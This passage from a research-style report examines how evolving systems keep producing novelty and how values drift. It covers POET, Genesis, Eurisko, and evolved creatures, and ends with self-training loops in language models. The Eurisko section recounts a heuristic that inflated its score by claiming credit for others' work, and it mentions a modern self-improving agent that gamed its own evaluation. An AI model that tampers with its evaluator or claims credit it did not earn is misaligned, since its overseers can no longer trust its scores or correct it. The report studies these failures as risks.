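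The first version of POET compared courses by hand-chosen features, such as roughness and stump height. Enhanced POET compares courses by how the walkers rank on each one. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised ranks last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, but first on tall stumps, because the gait carries it over them.

POET spreads the ranks evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so three walkers get −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If a second course reverses their order, the distance between the courses is

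√(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

Two courses that look different but rank the walkers identically are at distance zero, so a course counts as new only if it ranks them in a new way. This measure needed about 82 per cent more computing than the hand-picked features to reach the same results, but it can work in worlds for which nobody has chosen features.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of continued novelty, which counts the courses that a run has created and later solved. A course counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker produced before it. The measure therefore excludes repeats of old challenges and impossible courses.

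In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because the courses contained only a few types of obstacle. Enhanced POET draws its landscapes with a *compositional pattern-producing network*, or CPPN, a small network that calculates the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can add parts to it, so the landscapes can become more and more detailed. The count kept rising through all 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They expect the count to level off eventually, when the walker's body could not cross any new course.

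Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, suspected that the walkers' networks were too small. With networks of fixed size, the rate at which walkers solved new courses fell after about 13,000 rounds. When the networks could grow, the best version kept solving new courses at a steady rate. But Nasir and colleagues ran each version only twice, and the growing networks also used a different training method and more computation. The best version generally had fewer nodes than the fixed networks, so network size can't easily explain the difference. It may have done better partly because it tried a wider range of actions.

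POET kept producing new problems and new skills, but the walkers' goal stayed the same in all these versions. Each walker earned points for moving quickly from left to right.

### Evolution without a fitness score

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, tested whether evolution could continue with no such reward. The system, Genesis, has 512 agents on a grid of reacting chemicals. Each agent can move, release a chemical or do nothing. Larger genomes use more energy, and Genesis rejects any offspring that would use more than a set amount. Sharma started with a score for gathering energy and reduced its weight to zero over 2,000 generations.

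Seven of the 12 runs, each 10,000 generations long, stayed active after the score was gone. In the others, genomes required too many resources, one lineage took over, or mutations built up without any useful effect. Two regulating mechanisms kept the successful runs going. One adjusted the limit so that 70 to 90 per cent of the population stayed viable. The other cut back dominant lineages and restored archived genomes when novelty fell too low. Switching off either one raised the failure rate from 42 to over 90 per cent.

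These mechanisms make "without fitness" an overstatement. Genesis had no single score, but its archive favoured variety. *The Fitness Function Is the Bug*, a post by the system's developer, explains that selection still compared agents on survival, efficiency and the stability of their interactions.

Complexity also levelled off in every successful run. Sharma measured it by how far a compression program could shorten records of the agents' behaviour, and this measure settled between 140 and 155. The agents kept changing but stopped becoming more complex.

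Sharma then tested whether the agents could raise the ceiling by altering their environment. In ten runs, the agents released chemicals that stayed on the grid, while in ten control runs they used the same energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, complexity hadn't grown in either group. The agents' actions were equally complex in both, and their behaviour hadn't adapted to the chemicals.

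Sharma blames the genome's fixed set of instructions. It may also matter that the limit on offspring depended on the genome's cost, and the chemicals didn't affect that cost. In Chromaria, by contrast, each new body changed where other creatures could plant and so reproduce. Altering the environment may sustain novelty only when it changes what creatures must do to reproduce.

In a third experiment, Sharma replaced the list of instructions with an indirect encoding, a CPPN that generates the agent's behaviour, and also grouped similar agents into species so that established designs wouldn't immediately drive out new ones. In four runs of 5,000 generations, genome complexity and the number of species began to diverge from those in control runs. The result is preliminary, and because Sharma made both changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered.

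In a later version, the environments evolved as well, and the agents' networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma capped the networks at 52 nodes, evolution stagnated by generation 1,200 with three species instead of 12. This supports the condition that complexity needs room to grow. But Sharma could remove 80 per cent of the large network's connections before its performance suffered. Sharma thinks this is because the network's function is spread across many parts, though it could also mean that much of the growth was unnecessary. These tests used a single random seed, and 5,000 generations may be too few to reveal a new ceiling.

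### What the conditions would mean for values

Some of these conditions apply to value systems almost unchanged. Others are only analogies, because they depend on something that organisms have and values may lack. In the table, "direct" means that a condition keeps its meaning when applied to values. None of these experiments tested the conditions on values.

| Condition | Claim about values | Type of translation |
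|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | New values need to meet a minimum standard, not beat every alternative | Direct, if something screens the changes |
| Room for complexity | The agent can store any number of goals and distinctions | Direct |
| More complex offspring | A revision can add goals as well as change their weights | Direct |
| Workable small steps | Each small change in values leaves an agent that still functions | Direct |
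| Reliable reproduction | Most of a value system survives each revision | Analogy for a lone agent, direct for one that builds successors |
| Newcomers create opportunities | Agents create situations that call for new values | Analogy: new situations may call only for new skills |
| Individuals choose their interactions | Agents choose the experiences that shape their values | Analogy: a chosen experience may leave values unchanged |
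| Continuing drive | Something keeps making the current values inadequate | Analogy, unless an evaluator's demands keep changing |

The original errand agent fails two of the direct conditions because it can't add goals. Letting it write new goals would fix that, but what happened next would depend on how its developer screened the changes.

Suppose the developer tests ten drafts of the agent's values. Keeping only the draft with the highest score pulls the agent towards whatever the score rewards. If the developer keeps every draft that completes 90 per cent of its tasks without a complaint, drafts with quite different priorities can survive. But a draft could drop a goal the test doesn't cover, such as privacy, and still pass, just as Chromaria's creatures could change colour as long as they kept planting.

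POET shows why new situations alone may not produce new values. Its walkers faced new courses for 60,000 rounds but pursued the same goal on all of them. Similarly, an errand agent that starts working for a hospital might learn to handle medicines while still caring only about its original four goals.

### Why lasting novelty may be unsafe

If an agent's values did keep developing, they could develop into bad ones. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that open-ended AI is especially hard to keep aligned. They start from the definition of novelty. Let Mₜ be an observer's model of the system, based on everything it has produced up to time t, and let L be the model's error in predicting a later product A. The system counts as novel if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* with a larger expected error:

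E[L(Mₜ, A at t′)] < E[L(Mₜ, A at t*)].

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore keep meeting products that are harder to predict, and can't tell in advance whether they will be safe. Sheth and colleagues add that an open-ended system's goals can evolve while it runs, so an alignment test it passes today may soon be out of date. Its original safety training may also fail in situations nobody anticipated, and individually safe components may interact in harmful ways.

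An unpredictable system may still be safe. Nobody can predict the colours of Chromaria's later creatures, but each one that reproduces under the criterion has passed the planting test. Testing every new product can guarantee one property even when the others are unpredictable, but only if the test can check that property. An agent with bad values might behave well on every test and do harm only in a situation the tests didn't include.

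Sheth and colleagues recommend firm rules, human oversight and safety tests that change with the system. They accept that rules close off part of the search, but argue that a system can remain open-ended in the rest. They also propose that no open-ended system can be fast, novel and safe at the same time. They give examples such as drug discovery, where checking each result properly slows the search, but they don't prove the claim or test it experimentally.

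They also consider the objections that too much caution would hold back useful research and that current systems aren't capable enough to do great harm. The second objection gets weaker as systems improve. Neither objection is a reason to expect good values to survive on their own.

Suppose the errand agent has 20 goals, including privacy, and every month it replaces one at random with a goal it has never had. Its values never settle, but the chance of privacy remaining after five years is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. To keep that goal, the developer would have to exempt it from replacement or reject every revision that drops it.

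## Eurisko: a program that could edit its own scores

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had to protect part of a program called Eurisko from its own revisions. Eurisko searched for new ideas and could rewrite the rules that guided its search and the scores that ranked those rules. The scores determined what Eurisko worked on and kept, so they were a large part of its value system. One rule reached almost the highest possible score without doing anything useful.

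### Why AM ran out of discoveries

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as "look for examples of a new concept". AM altered and combined its concepts, and used some of the heuristics to identify interesting results. It started from sets and reached numbers, multiplication and primes.

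After AM had made about 200 discoveries, its share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10, as Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. By then AM was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics were suited to sets, and it couldn't write new ones for number theory. But when Lenat added some by hand, the share of good concepts rose only slightly, so a lack of heuristics may not have been the only problem.

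Lenat gives another reason in *EURISKO* (1983). AM made new concepts by editing the definitions of existing ones, which were written in Lisp, a programming language well suited to mathematics. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets produced a sensible, broader concept. These edits often worked while definitions were a couple of lines long. Later definitions ran to half a page, and the same kinds of edit rarely produced anything useful.

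### Units, Worth and the agenda

Eurisko stores its knowledge in *units*, records made of labelled *slots*. One slot, Worth, holds a score from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are units too, so they have scores, and they can inspect, copy and change one another. The Worth slot also has its own unit, which has a Worth score.

Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for Traveller, a futuristic war game. Eurisko's unit for the energy gun had two scores. The first rated the gun as a weapon, and it fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that heavy armour made ships immune to the gun. The second rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's research, and it fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko compared the gun with other weapons and learned little. The battles checked the first score, but the second depended on Eurisko's own records of which work had been fruitful.

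The *agenda* is a list of possible tasks, each with a rating and the reasons for doing it. Eurisko takes the task with the highest rating, runs the relevant heuristics, reviews the results and adds any new tasks they suggest. A log that Lenat (1981) saved on 24 March includes the code of a heuristic called H1, which rated a task by averaging H1's own Worth with the Worth of the concept involved. Under this formula, a heuristic with a Worth of 999 would rate a task about a 500-point concept at about 750, while a heuristic with a Worth of 500 would rate the same task at 500. Eurisko would therefore do the tasks proposed by a heuristic sooner if that heuristic had a higher Worth.

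### Heuristics that made heuristics

Lenat first applied AM's methods unchanged to heuristics, and the results were terrible. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that learning new heuristics was much harder than it had seemed. Each heuristic was two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and most edits broke them. Over about six years, Lenat divided these blocks among many specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce useful heuristics.

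For example, one heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12 by changing an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The new version appeared relevant much more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or". Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the one against replacing "and" with "or", along with a variant of another.

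In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was powerful for set theory or number theory.

### The rule that took credit and the rule that deleted itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached nearly the maximum Worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. After watching it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

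During an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", Eurisko made another heuristic, which called for deleting every machine-made heuristic. It happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat's group had foreseen something similar. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a project description in Lenat's files, mentions a heuristic for destroying any unit that requires too much record-keeping, and notes that it might one day destroy itself.

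A simplified example shows why the two heuristics had such different outcomes. Suppose every heuristic starts with a Worth of 500 and gains 20 points for each valuable conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. In each round, A discovers two conjectures and B discovers one. C discovers none, but it adds its name to the list of discoverers for all three. After ten rounds, Eurisko creates D, which deletes machine-made heuristics one at a time.

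| Heuristic | Made by | Worth at start | Worth after ten rounds | If D deletes itself first | If D deletes itself last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: discovers two per round | Lenat | 500 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| B: discovers one per round | Eurisko | 500 | 700 | 700 | Deleted |
| C: claims all three | Eurisko | 500 | 1,000 (the maximum) | 1,000 | Deleted |
| D: deletes machine-made heuristics | Eurisko | – | 500 | Deleted | Deleted |

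C gains as many points per round as all the honest heuristics combined, so none of them can overtake it. Splitting the credit for each conjecture equally among its listed discoverers wouldn't help, because A would gain 20 points a round, B 10 and C 30. If C could not edit the list of discoverers, its Worth would have stayed at 500.

Self-crediting can also spread. Eurisko tends to make new versions of heuristics that seem successful, and any version of C that adds its own name to every discovery gains as much credit as C, while a new version of A has to discover something to earn credit. But C depends on other heuristics for discoveries to claim, much as Tierra's parasites depended on their hosts. If copies of C replaced all the honest heuristics, there would be no new discoveries to claim. The old scores might remain high, but they would no longer reflect useful work.

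D deletes itself because it belongs to the class it deletes. The order of deletion affects only how much else it deletes first, and Lenat was lucky with the order. A value system that included D would have to change, whereas one with C at the top would tend to keep C there.

### The protected layer

Lenat found it hard to prevent this kind of cheating, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

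When an agent can edit everything about itself, including its evaluator, it can raise its score by doing better work or by changing how the score is calculated. Changing the calculation is often easier, and the altered score then makes it hard to see that the work hasn't improved. At least one modern self-improving agent has also gamed its own evaluation. Adding another internal check doesn't solve the problem if the agent can edit that check too, so some part of the evaluation has to be out of the agent's reach.

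The drawback is that the agent can't improve the protected part, so any mistake in it remains until a person fixes it. This probably mattered little for Eurisko. Lenat had hoped the program would improve the code that controlled its operation, but its attempts always introduced bugs.

Protecting the evaluator also doesn't stop a program from exploiting weaknesses in what the evaluator rewards. In Traveller, damage to a crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Eurisko hadn't changed the rules, and in this case Lenat welcomed the loophole because the aim was to win.

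### How much Lenat contributed

Eurisko's fleets won the national Traveller tournaments in 1981 and 1982. These wins show that its search could produce effective designs, but not that its values would have stayed sound without supervision. The designs took about 1,300 hours of computing. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat removed heuristics that seemed invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone.

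Eurisko therefore had a human evaluator as well as its own scores, and its values rarely had long to drift before Lenat corrected them. He also intervened against H59, so nobody knows whether it would have displaced the useful heuristics.

Eurisko did run out of new ideas in at least one area, the Traveller fleet game. During one run, it gave the game its own agenda. That agenda shrank as the ideas ran out, and days later Eurisko merged it back into the agenda for games in general. Lenat had entered 146 units by hand for Traveller, so he might have had to add more material for Eurisko to keep finding new ideas.

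The evidence for H59 is also thin. Lenat didn't publish its code. In Johnson's slightly different version of the story, the heuristic searched existing concepts for those with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator. The trick is essentially the same, but Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so his account isn't independent confirmation.

### What the recovered program shows

For decades, outsiders couldn't check these accounts against the program. Lenat said he hadn't kept a copy, and his files in an archive of old Stanford computer data were password-protected until his death in 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code there that November. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on modern computers. The code needed almost no changes to run, which is good evidence that Eurisko was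 a real, working program. The forum post *eurisko lives* reports that the people working on it planned to release the Traveller material later, so the first release couldn't be used to test the tournament story. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of the code.

The most informative evidence so far comes from logs of Eurisko's runs in March 1981, which show that it treated its scores as ordinary data. It made a copy of H1 with a Worth of 535 instead of 711, and a copy of another heuristic, H5, with 520 instead of 709. In another copy of H1, it changed the formula for scoring new conjectures to use a different heuristic's Worth. The logs don't confirm the story of H59. The highest-numbered heuristic in the log from 24 March is H15, so H59 probably appeared later.

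Judging from the logs, H59's trick would have been easy. Each task carried a list of the heuristics that deserved credit for it, and H5's code added H5's name to that list. A heuristic that could edit other records would only have needed to add its own name to the lists for work it hadn't done. Credit could also go to the wrong heuristic by accident. When Eurisko edited the part of H5 that proposed tasks, the new copy's credit line still contained H5's name, so the original would have received credit for the copy's work.

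High scores also protected heuristics from deletion. In a log from 20 March, Lenat (1981) recorded the code of a heuristic for removing concepts that led to "lots of garbage". The heuristic checked whether anything a concept had produced had proved useful, but it deleted only concepts with a Worth of 175 or less, so it would not have deleted H59, whose Worth was near 999.

A task's rating could rise without any change to the scoring code. On 20 March, a task to find examples of squaring had one reason and a rating of 824. Four days later, it listed the same reason twice and had a rating of 924. Later in that run, Eurisko made the same conjecture about H5 six times in a row, and the resulting task had 16 reasons and a rating of 1,000. Eurisko seems to have counted repetition as extra support, and protecting the scoring code from edits would have preserved that mistake.

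At the end of the run on 24 March, Eurisko looked for examples of the concept "Anything" and recorded 951. Many were novel only in a trivial way. They were lists containing only other lists, with the innermost ones empty, and each was one item longer than the last. Eurisko could have continued this series until it ran out of memory. A user interrupted the next task and tried to open the unit to see what had happened, but the computer ran out of memory.

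## Ackley and Littman: inherited goals that evolve

Lenat kept Eurisko from editing a small part of its own code. In their 1991 paper *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures whose goals were fixed for life and could change only between generations. One long-lived population still ended up with goals that worked against its survival. The simulation is useful here because each creature has an explicit value system, separate from the part that acts.

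### Two networks in each creature

Each creature has two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* turns what the creature senses into a number that rates its situation. The *action network* turns the same information into a move in one of four directions. A creature inherits its evaluation network and the starting weights of its action network, and learning changes only the action network. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the evaluation network as the creature's innate goals and desires, such as "being near food is good".

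At each step, the creature compares its new rating E with the previous one:

r = E(now) − E(before).

Learning makes the last move more likely in similar situations if r is positive, and less likely if r is negative. If a creature steps towards a plant and its rating rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it becomes more likely to approach plants. A creature that inherited a dislike of plants would see its rating fall after the same step, and would learn to avoid food. It couldn't discover the mistake by learning, because it learns only from its own ratings.

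The creatures live on a grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Moving uses energy, and eating restores it. Carnivores injure the creatures, which can hide in trees. A creature dies if it runs out of energy or health. One with enough energy can reproduce by copying its genes with some mutations or by combining them with a neighbour's.

As in Tierra, no formula scores the creatures. Goals spread if creatures that have them leave more offspring, so the world, including the other creatures, is the evaluator. Offspring don't inherit anything their parents learned. A creature that has spent its life learning to approach food passes on the action weights it was born with.

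### Which populations lasted longest

Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. They also included creatures with fixed random networks and creatures that moved at random. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both abilities took the longest to die out. Populations that could only learn lasted nearly as long, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

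The original paper gave no measures of variation and left out many settings, including the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

| Population | Average steps survived | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
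|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The rebuilt version gave the same order for the three main groups, but evolution alone did slightly worse than random movement. That may be because 2,000 steps leave little time for selection to find good starting weights, while mutations can do damage from the first generation.

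When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning alone survived for 1,149 steps on average. This was longer than neural-network populations survived with both learning and evolution.

These runs are too short to test Ackley and Littman's account of their long-lived population, because the effects they described appeared over more than three million steps.

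### How learning can guide evolution

The first of those effects was a version of the *Baldwin effect*, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. If a skill helps survival, creatures that can learn it leave more offspring. Their survival gives mutations more time to make the skill instinctive. If the skill stays useful for long enough, later generations may be born with it.

*Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* explains that creatures inherit only the ability to learn, although the effect looks like the inheritance of learned behaviour. It adds that the effect depends on the drawbacks of learning as well as its benefits. A creature that has to discover that carnivores are dangerous may die in the process, so being born with the right response is an advantage.

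Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the standard model of the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each creature has 20 connections, and only one combination of settings is useful. A gene can fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it for the creature to learn. The creature gets 1,000 guesses at the settings left open, and the sooner it succeeds, the higher its fitness.

There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Without learning, a creature with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour partial progress. Now suppose ten settings are fixed correctly and the creature learns the other ten by guessing. Each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so the creature has a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within its 1,000 attempts. A mutation that correctly fixes one more setting raises that chance to 86 per cent, so selection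 can favour each small improvement. In the experiments, evolution found the full combination only with learning.

The pressure to replace learning with instinct weakens as learning gets easier. A creature with one open setting needs two guesses on average, so fixing that setting saves only one. As Mitchell and Forrest note, if a trait is too easy to learn, there is little reason for it to become innate.

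A changing environment also works against the Baldwin effect, because an instinct that suits one generation may not suit the next. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) observes that most simulations of the effect use environments that stay the same or change slowly, conditions that favour it. It also cautions that letting evolution change one part of a network and learning change another doesn't by itself demonstrate the effect. Demonstrating it requires evidence that something creatures previously had to learn has become instinctive.

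### How the long-lived population lost its goals

Ackley and Littman looked for that evidence in the genes. If mutations in a gene are harmful, selection removes the creatures that carry them, so the gene stays much the same across the population. If mutations make no difference, variants can accumulate.

In the early generations, the evaluation genes for being near food varied little, while the action genes for approaching food varied more. Creatures still had to learn to approach food, so they needed to value being near it. Later, the action genes became more uniform and the evaluation genes more variable, which suggests that creatures were now born tending to approach food and no longer needed to value being near it.

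Chance doesn't easily explain why one set of genes became more variable. A gene can become uniform by chance when one family happens to take over, but every creature carries both sets of genes, so a takeover would tend to make both more uniform. Even so, Mitchell and Forrest wrote in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

Ackley and Littman used a second effect, *shielding*, to explain the population's eventual extinction. The inherited action network already made the creatures good at evading carnivores, which shielded the evaluation network's genes for rating carnivores. Creatures with bad ratings survived about as well as those with good ones, so selection stopped removing the bad ratings. The evaluations became maladapted, meaning a creature that learned from them would have got worse at surviving.

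The shield was incomplete because the creatures never stopped learning. Suppose a creature is born with a 95 per cent chance of evading a carnivore, but its evaluation network rates carnivores as good. Whenever it gets away, the network's rating of its situation falls, so learning weakens the instinct to evade. If each encounter reduces the odds of evasion by a tenth, the chance is still 93 per cent after three encounters but only 45 per cent after 30.

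If most creatures reproduce after only a few encounters with carnivores, selection against the bad goal is weak. But if carnivores become more common, or creatures start to live longer before they reproduce, the same goal could become deadly across the whole population at once. Shielding could therefore lead to extinction long after the goals went wrong. This account doesn't prove that it did so here, because it rests on one population, and small populations can also die out by chance.

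### When behaviour no longer depends on values

The mechanism applies to any inherited value. Let v be a value, b the behaviour it affects and w the number of offspring. The strength of selection on the value is

dw/dv = (dw/db) × (db/dv).

Selection protects a value only if the value affects behaviour and that behaviour affects reproduction. Shielding reduces the value's effect on behaviour, because the creature behaves in much the same way whatever it values. When the errand agent lost its privacy goal, the way it handled private information had no effect on selection, because none of the developer's tests involved any.

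Once selection stops, inherited goals change by neutral drift. Suppose each birth has a 1 per cent chance of reversing whether a creature rates carnivores as good or bad. In a large population where every creature starts with the right rating, about 57 per cent have it after 100 generations, and the share approaches one half as more generations pass.

The ratings lose their connection to what keeps the creature alive, but they don't collapse into a simple fixed point. They wander within the range the network can represent and end up no simpler than before.

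One could object that the population's values moved to the action network instead of deteriorating. This report defines a value system as whatever ranks outcomes or actions, and the action network ranks actions. A creature that flees carnivores by instinct is in effect treating them as bad, however its evaluation network rates them. On this view, the population kept its most important value and lost only a redundant copy of it.

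That is a fair description of the creatures' behaviour in familiar situations. But the instinct covers only responses that have already evolved, while the evaluation network determines what the creature learns next. If a new kind of carnivore required a different escape, creatures with the old evaluations could learn it, while those with the drifted ones would learn the wrong response.

Losing the connection to reward can also be an improvement. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved neural networks that had ten steps to reach a target on a plane. The networks saw the target's position in a coordinate system rotated by a different amount in each version of the task, so each network had to learn how its movements related to what it saw. It received a reward at the end of each trial for finishing close to the target.

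With ordinary reinforcement learning, a network needed more than 3,000 trials to perform well. Evolution could add connections that let other information influence learning, such as how the target seemed to move after each action. The evolved networks learned 300 times as fast and no longer used the reward.

Arnold and colleagues call this a variant of the Baldwin effect, in which a way of learning, rather than a particular behaviour, becomes innate. The reward couldn't drift, because it came from the task and not from the networks' genes. But if the networks had inherited their own reward functions, selection would not have preserved them. The aim of reaching the target would have survived only in the way the networks learned, so they might have struggled with a task that needed a different aim.

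The errand agent could develop a shield by saving plans that worked. At first, it would use its four weights to rank plans for every task. After a year, it might have a saved plan for 95 per cent of them and use its weights only for the rest. If the weights then developed small errors, a developer who checked the agent's everyday work would notice little. A better test would be to clear the saved plans or give the agent unfamiliar tasks, so that its behaviour depended on its weights again.

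### Rewards that parents revise

In Ackley and Littman's world, a creature's experience could affect its descendants' goals only through survival and reproduction. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested a more direct route, in which parents revise the goals they pass on.

Bailey's creatures, called Ents, live in a simulated three-dimensional world measuring 20 by 20 metres. Plants grow from light, and Ents eat the plants, each other, or "cakes" that they make from inedible fruit. They can also collect coins and exchange several kinds of goods and services. Every action uses energy. An Ent dies if it starves, suffers too much damage or reaches the end of its lifespan.

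The Ents learn by reinforcement from a reward function with several components, each multiplied by a coefficient. For each component, a newborn inherits from its mother the coefficient and the amount of reward to expect from that component over time. When the newborn becomes a parent, it passes on both numbers, updated based on its own experience. Bailey calls this method RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation.

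Bailey then gave the population challenges it could survive only by greatly changing its behaviour. The Ents gave up a behaviour that their original reward function encouraged but that turned out to harm them. They also did more of a beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to new items in their world. Nobody adjusted the rewards from outside or told the Ents to survive.

These results show that a population can correct bad values while still acting on them. Shielding was probably less of a danger here because the Ents kept learning their behaviour from the rewards, so a bad coefficient kept having consequences. The direct updates may also have helped, since an experience could change the next generation's rewards without a lucky mutation.

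But the Ents had a fixed set of possible actions, and Bailey acknowledges that a complete method would also need to discover new actions and reward them. In this respect the Ents resemble the original errand agent. Their values adapted to new circumstances, which is evidence against early stagnation, but they did so within a space that Bailey had laid out, so the result is not evidence of open-endedness.

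### Whether evolved values have a fixed point

If the best values depend on the world, and the world keeps changing, then values might never settle. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument about reward functions. For an agent in environment E, the best reward function is the one that maximises expected fitness F after the agent has learned from it:

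R* = argmax over R of the expected value of F(behaviour learned from R in E, E).

When an agent's environment includes other agents, E depends on how they behave. If they learn or evolve, E changes, and R* may change too. Abrantes and colleagues therefore argue that there is "no clear fixed point" to which the evolution of reward functions would converge, but they don't test this claim.

The argument shows that the target can move, but not that it must keep moving. Suppose creatures and carnivores can each prefer one of two feeding sites, A or B. In every generation, carnivores come to prefer the site that the creatures preferred in the last one, while creatures come to prefer the site that the carnivores did not. If both start at A, their preferences run

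| Generation | Creatures prefer | Carnivores prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | A | B |
| 5 | A | A |

and the cycle begins again. These values never settle, but they never produce anything new either.

Now suppose the two species benefit from meeting, as flowers and bees do. If both prefer site A, neither gains by changing, so their preferences are at a fixed point even though both species can evolve. So the claim by Abrantes and colleagues holds for some conflicts of interest, but not for every world in which other agents adapt.

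A fixed environment doesn't guarantee a fixed point either. Shielded evaluations can keep changing there because the changes don't affect fitness. A changing reward function could therefore be following a moving target, or it could have stopped affecting fitness. One way to tell is to restore an ancestor's values in a living agent. The agent should do worse if its values have been following a target. If they are shielded, the change should make little difference until the agent faces something unfamiliar.

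Abrantes and colleagues also offer a way for values to stay the same while the world changes. They give each agent a fixed reward based on the survival and reproduction of its genes, including the copies that relatives carry. An agent with this reward can abandon a failing strategy without changing its goal. In two simple environments, the agents became better at surviving and reproducing than those produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The reward stays aligned with fitness, though it may not be the best reward for learning. The agents can have it only because the simulation calculates it for them.

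Bailey explains why such a broad goal can be hard to learn from. A simulated animal rewarded only for surviving offspring would have to find food, avoid danger and find a mate before it received any reward, and would be unlikely to do all of this by chance. Narrower goals, such as valuing food, give useful feedback much sooner, but they are the ones that can become outdated when the world changes.

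## Language models trained on answers they selected

Bailey's Ents revised the rewards that their offspring inherited. A language model can change its own values in a comparable way, by training on answers it wrote. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge (a person, another program or the model itself) keeps the ones it prefers, and further training makes the model more likely to write answers like those. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Developers use such loops partly because human-written training data is running short.

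### What a fixed judge does

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt and gives each a third of the time. The judge scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and these scores never change. The judge picks one answer at random from a large batch of the model's answers, with an answer that scores r being e^r times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0. The model then learns to give each answer as often as the judge would pick it.

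Each round therefore multiplies an answer's share by e^r, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^(r(x)) / Zₜ.

Here pₜ(x) is the share of answer x after t rounds, and Zₜ is the average of e^r over the model's current answers. The three shares start equal, so after t rounds they are proportional to e^(rt).

| Rounds | Share of answer scored 0 | Share of answer scored 0.5 | Share of answer scored 1 |
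|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

After ten rounds, the shares are in the ratio 1 to 148 to 22,026. The middle answer has a fairly good score, but it almost disappears because its multiplier is smaller than the top answer's in every round.

Real judges compare only a few candidates at a time, which slows the process. If a judge compares K candidates at a time, no answer's share can grow more than K-fold in a round. With two candidates, the top answer's share rises to 41 per cent in the first round instead of 51.

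### Where the loop ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) that such a loop converges to the highest-scoring answers and keeps their starting proportions relative to each other. Suppose two answers tie for the top score, and the model starts by giving them 30 and 10 per cent of the time. It ends up giving them 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and almost never gives any other answer.

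The more differences between answers the judge ignores, the more variety survives. A judge that checks only whether a sum is correct gives the same score to a terse explanation and a chatty one, so in theory both survive. If many complicated sets of values tied for the top score, repeated rounds of selection and training would settle on a mixture of them.

The proof depends on a link between variety and improvement. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

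((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var is the variance and r* is the highest score. The more the scores vary, the larger this guaranteed rise. Improvement stops only when all the answers have the same score, even if that score is low. A model that gave only the middle answer would be in an absorbing state.

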